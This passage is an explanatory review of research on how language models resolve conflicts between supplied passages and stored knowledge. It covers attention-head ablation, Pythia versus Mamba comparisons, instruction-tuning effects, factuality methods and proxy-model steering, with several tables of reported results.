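Researchers are less sure which part of the network supplies the stored fact. Earlier research located factual recall largely in the feed-forward blocks. But Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it studied without changing a model's predictions much, possibly because attention also stores knowledge.

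### Scaling a single attention head

A single attention head can strongly influence which answer a model gives. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. One of the 62,992 prompts contained the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. The main model was Pythia 1.4B, which has 384 heads.

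The researchers looked for an attention head that consistently favoured the stored capital, then multiplied its output by −0.7. The share of answers with the planted capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share with the stored one fell from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier reversed the head's output so that it counted against the stored answer, so the effect is probably larger than switching the head off would produce.

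Getting the model to give stored answers more often was much harder. Strengthening the same head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because the feed-forward blocks also hold facts.

Because Pythia's training text is public, the researchers could count how often each name appeared there instead of using a substitute such as page views. The model gave the stored capital more often for countries that appeared frequently. It also accepted obscure planted cities, such as Palikir, more readily than famous ones, such as Beijing, perhaps because the model already associates a famous city strongly with another country. Both patterns disappeared when they reversed the head.

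But the head did not control the choice between memory and prompt for every kind of fact. On a broader set, such as which company developed a product, the same change made both the stored and the planted answers less common and produced more invalid ones. The head mainly promoted geographical words, so Yu and colleagues conclude that it holds knowledge of a particular subject rather than a general representation of truth.

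### Heads that change roles

In 2024, Jin and co-authors developed a method that finds "memory heads" and "context heads" and removes one kind so that the model favours the source used by the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, questioned whether heads have such fixed roles. They removed heads from Gemma, a small Google model, and measured the probability that it would name a false capital city planted in the prompt. The claim was either a single sentence or a coherent passage with supporting detail. The table shows the change in that probability for four influential heads.

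| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With the single sentence, all four heads made the planted answer less likely, since removing any of them made it more likely. With the coherent passage, two of the four made it more likely, probably because a head's output depends on what earlier layers pass to it. The same head can therefore favor either source.

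This also makes the combined effect of several changes hard to predict from their separate effects. With the coherent passage, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of only 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. But removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone had helped.

Specialised attention heads may also be more typical of older models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. Resetting neurons in the FakeContext-Bench experiment had only a small effect, which also suggests that the influence of supplied text is spread widely across the network. None of these experiments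 examined the internals of a leading commercial model.

### Pythia models and matched Mamba models

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared models with and without attention. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models keep a running summary of the text and can't look back at individual words. The researchers formed five pairs, each matching a Pythia model with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same collection of text.

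They tested 111 facts, including the capital of Australia. In each conflict prompt, a false statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" appeared among unrelated true ones, such as "Cows produce milk". The table shows how often models repeated the false statement when the text had 31 lines. It leaves out the smallest pair of models, which often couldn't find the relevant line.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, all facts | Mamba, all facts | Pythia, facts both knew | Mamba, facts both knew |
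|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 92% | 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 94% | 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 97% | 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 95% | 75% |

In every pair, the Mamba model adopted the false statement less often than the Pythia model, and usually gave the true answer instead. Mamba's rate also varied more with the type of fact. Across the four pairs, Mamba adopted the false statement 35% of the time for book authors and 67% for capitals, while Pythia did so at least 83% of the time for every type.

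However, the prompt told models to answer "using ONLY what the text says", and two worked examples showed them how, so "Sydney" was the requested

response. Mamba's lower rate may partly reflect a weaker ability to follow the text, which would be a disadvantage when the text is correct.

Sadi and colleagues tested whether models could read the relevant line by giving them true statements about facts they didn't know. Mamba 2.8B found the answer in the text for seven of eight such facts, but Mamba 1.4B, which differed most from its Pythia partner, did so for only four of six. Mamba 2.8B repeated 93.7% of the false statements in nine-line texts, compared with 76.3% in longer ones. In a pilot test with short texts and familiar facts, both 2.8B models repeated the false statement all 72 times. Mamba doesn't use attention, so attention evidently isn't necessary for a model to adopt false text.

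Removing attention didn't change closed-book accuracy on difficult questions. The two 2.8B models each answered only 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, but scores so close to zero could hardly have revealed a difference. On the 111 easier facts, Mamba did better in every pair. For example, Mamba 790M knew 97 and Pythia 1B only 27. Comparing the models on facts they both knew reduces the effect of this gap, but Mamba may still have known those facts more firmly.

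The same researchers also tested the effect of inserting a correct fact into a model's own answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. The researchers took 111 answers from three instruction-trained models in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced the wrong fact with the correct one, and had the models continue. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

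Replacing the original error with a different false fact worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one. With the correct fact, 54.6% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 60.8% with the new false one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When asked directly, the models got only 2 of the 111 answers right. The replacement seems to have helped by interrupting a chain of invented details rather than by supplying the correct fact.

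### How instruction tuning changes reliance on the text

Two models with the same architecture can treat a passage differently because training sets the strength of their internal connections. After pretraining, developers usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how this stage affected Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. At intervals during tuning, they asked the models questions about passages that contradicted the models' stored knowledge, and gave a point for each answer that followed the passage.

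As Llama 2 was trained on the TULU dataset, the score rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%, while its average on ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with the other models and with two other training sets. Telling the models to give priority to the passage didn't prevent the fall.

The later fall could be an improvement by the standards of *ClashEval*, since the passages were false. But the fall also occurred with instructions that involved no false claim. In one test, Llama 2 had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Its success rate rose from 40% to 70%, then declined as the model went back to the familiar ending, "fonder".

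Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the fall in the score. Training on related facts wasn't the main cause, because the score still fell after they removed the 5% of examples in another training set, Alpaca, that named countries or capitals. A shortage of examples with supplied text wasn't the main cause either, because the score still fell when they kept only the examples that included such text, about 30% of the set. It even fell when they trained the model on reading-comprehension questions whose answers appeared word for word in the passage.

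Their explanation distinguishes examples that require the text from those in which the text repeats something the model has already learned. For example, a model needs a passage saying that Emmy played the violin to answer which instrument Emmy played, but it may be able to answer the same question about Einstein without a passage.

Training changes a network most in response to its largest errors. At first, these come from examples like Emmy's, so the model learns to use the text. Once it handles those well, examples like Einstein's have more influence, and the model can reduce its remaining errors by relying on stored knowledge. Training on correct passages that agree with a model's stored knowledge can therefore make it rely less on passages.

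The researchers proved that this can happen in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. Under their assumptions, the first training step increases attention to the text and the second reduces it. They assume that there are at least as many examples like Emmy's as examples like Einstein's, that the step size is suitable, and that some of the weights are fixed. Attention to the text also rose and then fell in Llama 2, but they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

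Goyal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They removed the quarter of training examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the text. When the model was trained on the rest, its reliance on the text barely fell, but it did worse on the ordinary tests than after training on the full set.

Adding false passages to the training data was less successful. With an extra 10% of such passages added to the Alpaca data, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better at completing sayings with unfamiliar endings. Its reading-comprehension accuracy with correct passages fell from 76% to 62%. Similar training had raised accuracy with correct passages in the 2021 swapped-name experiment, so the effect depends on what else the model is learning.

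Training with useful documents can also make models depend on them too much. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the number of relevant documents in each training prompt for Qwen3 models from zero to eight. Models trained with more documents did better when the test prompt contained supporting text, but worse when it contained none, and false text misled them more easily. These results are compatible with the rise and fall in Llama 2, because that experiment followed models over the course of training, while the Qwen3 experiment compared models trained on different prompts.

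### Methods that raise factual accuracy

Some methods aim to make a model state its stored knowledge more accurately without retraining it. Contrastive decoding compares two sets of predictions, such as those from different layers, and amplifies the differences. Representation editing shifts the network's internal activity in a direction associated with true answers. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods make models less faithful to supplied text.

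Each prompt in the faithfulness test contained invented facts and a question that required several of them. One prompt stated that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The question asked for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. The expected answer was German, because Lee's wife was a US citizen.

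The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and FActScore measures the accuracy of individual claims in longer answers. The last column shows accuracy on the invented facts when the prompt included three worked examples.

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Followed invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| DoLa (contrastive decoding) | 60.8% | 61.3% | 52.3% |
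| ICD (contrastive decoding) | 69.1% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| ITI (representation editing) | 54.7% | 62.4% | 51.9% |
| TruthX (representation editing) | 73.9% | 65.3% | 26.7% |

Every method reduced the model's faithfulness to the supplied text by at least 16 points. Factual accuracy improved less consistently. TruthX raised the TruthfulQA score by 19 points but the FActScore by only 1.5, and two methods lowered the FActScore.

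Bi and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the words that differed between the text's answer and the stored answer. All the methods made the text's answer less likely and the stored answer more likely. In the ordinary 7B model, the probability of the text's answer was on average about 34 percentage points higher than that of the stored answer, but with TruthX it was about 8 points lower. TruthX and ITI also kept the network's internal activity closer to what it had been before the model read the new facts.

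A model can fail this test without relying on stored knowledge. The questions require several steps, so a method that damages reasoning would also lower the score. Bi and colleagues list one response as unfaithful even though it gave German as the answer "based on the provided context", then objected that this was incorrect.

### The three-regimes framework

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* offers a way to predict which source will win from the design of the prompt. It makes three predictions:

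- When the prompt contains only a contradictory passage, the quality of the passage matters most.
- When the model's stored answer is also in play, for instance because the model has just stated it, how well the model knows the fact matters most.
- When the instructions name the source to use, they matter most.

The paper tests these on five models. The table shows how often each adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover about 450 questions each, and the last two cover 100.

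| Model | Passage alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The prediction about instructions was the best supported. Under one instruction, the false sentence nearly always determined the answer. When three of the models were told to use stored knowledge instead, the same sentence seldom did. That instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so the stated preference for stored knowledge and the warning may both have contributed.

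The experiment didn't test the first prediction directly, because all the passages were short assertions of similar quality. The prediction is based mainly on the contrast between the swapped-name and fluent-passage experiments. The prediction also implies that the model's knowledge should matter little when a passage appears alone. This was true of four models, but Llama adopted 94.7% of the false answers about the least-viewed subjects and only 72.0% of those about the most-viewed.

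The second prediction held clearly for four models once they had stated their own answers. Llama's adoption rate fell from 84.6% for the least-viewed subjects to 53.8% for the most-viewed, and DeepSeek's fell from 64.4% to 43.4%. For Gemini, some ways of counting unclear answers removed the evidence for an effect.

The result also depended on how the researcher presented the model's stored answer. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its answer within a single prompt had almost no effect, and it still adopted 98.2% of the false answers. The rate fell to 84.0% only when its answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. In that version, the researcher also told the model in the next message that a new source disagreed, which may itself have made it less likely to adopt the false answers.

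The paper suggests that the single-prompt reminder failed to activate the stored answer, so the test belonged to the first situation. That may be right, but it makes the framework hard to refute, because the framework can't predict results if researchers need those results to tell which situation applies.

The table doesn't support ranking models by a general tendency to resist false answers, either. DeepSeek adopted the fewest false answers after first giving its own answer, partly because it then gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases. But it adopted the most when instructed to use its own knowledge.

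### Adjusting the balance while a model answers

Developers can also adjust the weight of supplied text without retraining the main model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, trained two small models for this purpose, one to follow the text and the other to follow stored knowledge. At each step, their method adjusts the large model's score for every possible next word:

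adjusted score = large model's score + *α* × (text-following model's score − memory-following model's score)

Suppose the large model scores Canberra 2 points above Sydney, which gives Canberra a probability of about 88% if these are the only options. The text-following model scores Sydney 3 points higher, and the memory-following model scores Canberra 1 point higher, so the difference between them favours Sydney by 4 points. With an *α* of 0.5, the two cities tie. With an *α* of 1, Sydney leads by 2 points, and with an *α* of −1, Canberra leads by 6.

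The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, using questions that the models had answered correctly without a passage. Each question now came with a false passage, and choosing the passage's answer counted as success. Their score, out of 100, gives more weight to harder conflicts. On one set of questions, the method raised the score from 38.1 to 66.7 for Llama and from 42.6 to 89.3 for Qwen. A prompt telling Llama to follow the text raised its score to 53.1, about half the gain from steering. Setting *α* to −2 lowered the score by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen.

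Strong steering in either direction slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy on a sample of general-knowledge questions, from 86.5% to 83.1% with an *α* of 2 and to 85.0% with an *α* of −2. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though OpenAI's interface showed only the probabilities of the five most likely next words.

Li and colleagues adjust attention heads to make a model favor a chosen source, either the prompt or what the model learned in training. They select heads that help that source in every type of conflict tested, then run the model twice. They record those heads' outputs in the first run and add scaled copies in the second, to avoid the interference between changes that occurred when they removed ten heads. They report that this can almost completely reverse a model's tendency to repeat a false answer, even when the answer appears in a coherent passage.

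Augenstein's group compared a wide range of methods for setting the weight of supplied text, from simple prompts to changes inside the network, and found that none was clearly best overall. Scoring can distort such comparisons. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt that allowed stored knowledge and one that forbade it produced answers in different formats. The automatic scorer didn't handle both formats equally well, so its results couldn't show the effect of changing the balance between supplied text and stored knowledge.

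A more basic objection is that no single setting suits both accurate and false text. An *α* that keeps a model answering "Canberra" despite a false passage would also make it more likely to reject an accurate report that a country has moved its capital. The two small models can't prevent this, because they were trained to follow or ignore text whether or not it was true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that constant reliance on supplied text is inadequate when its quality varies, but they chose *α* by hand and left automatic adjustment to future research.
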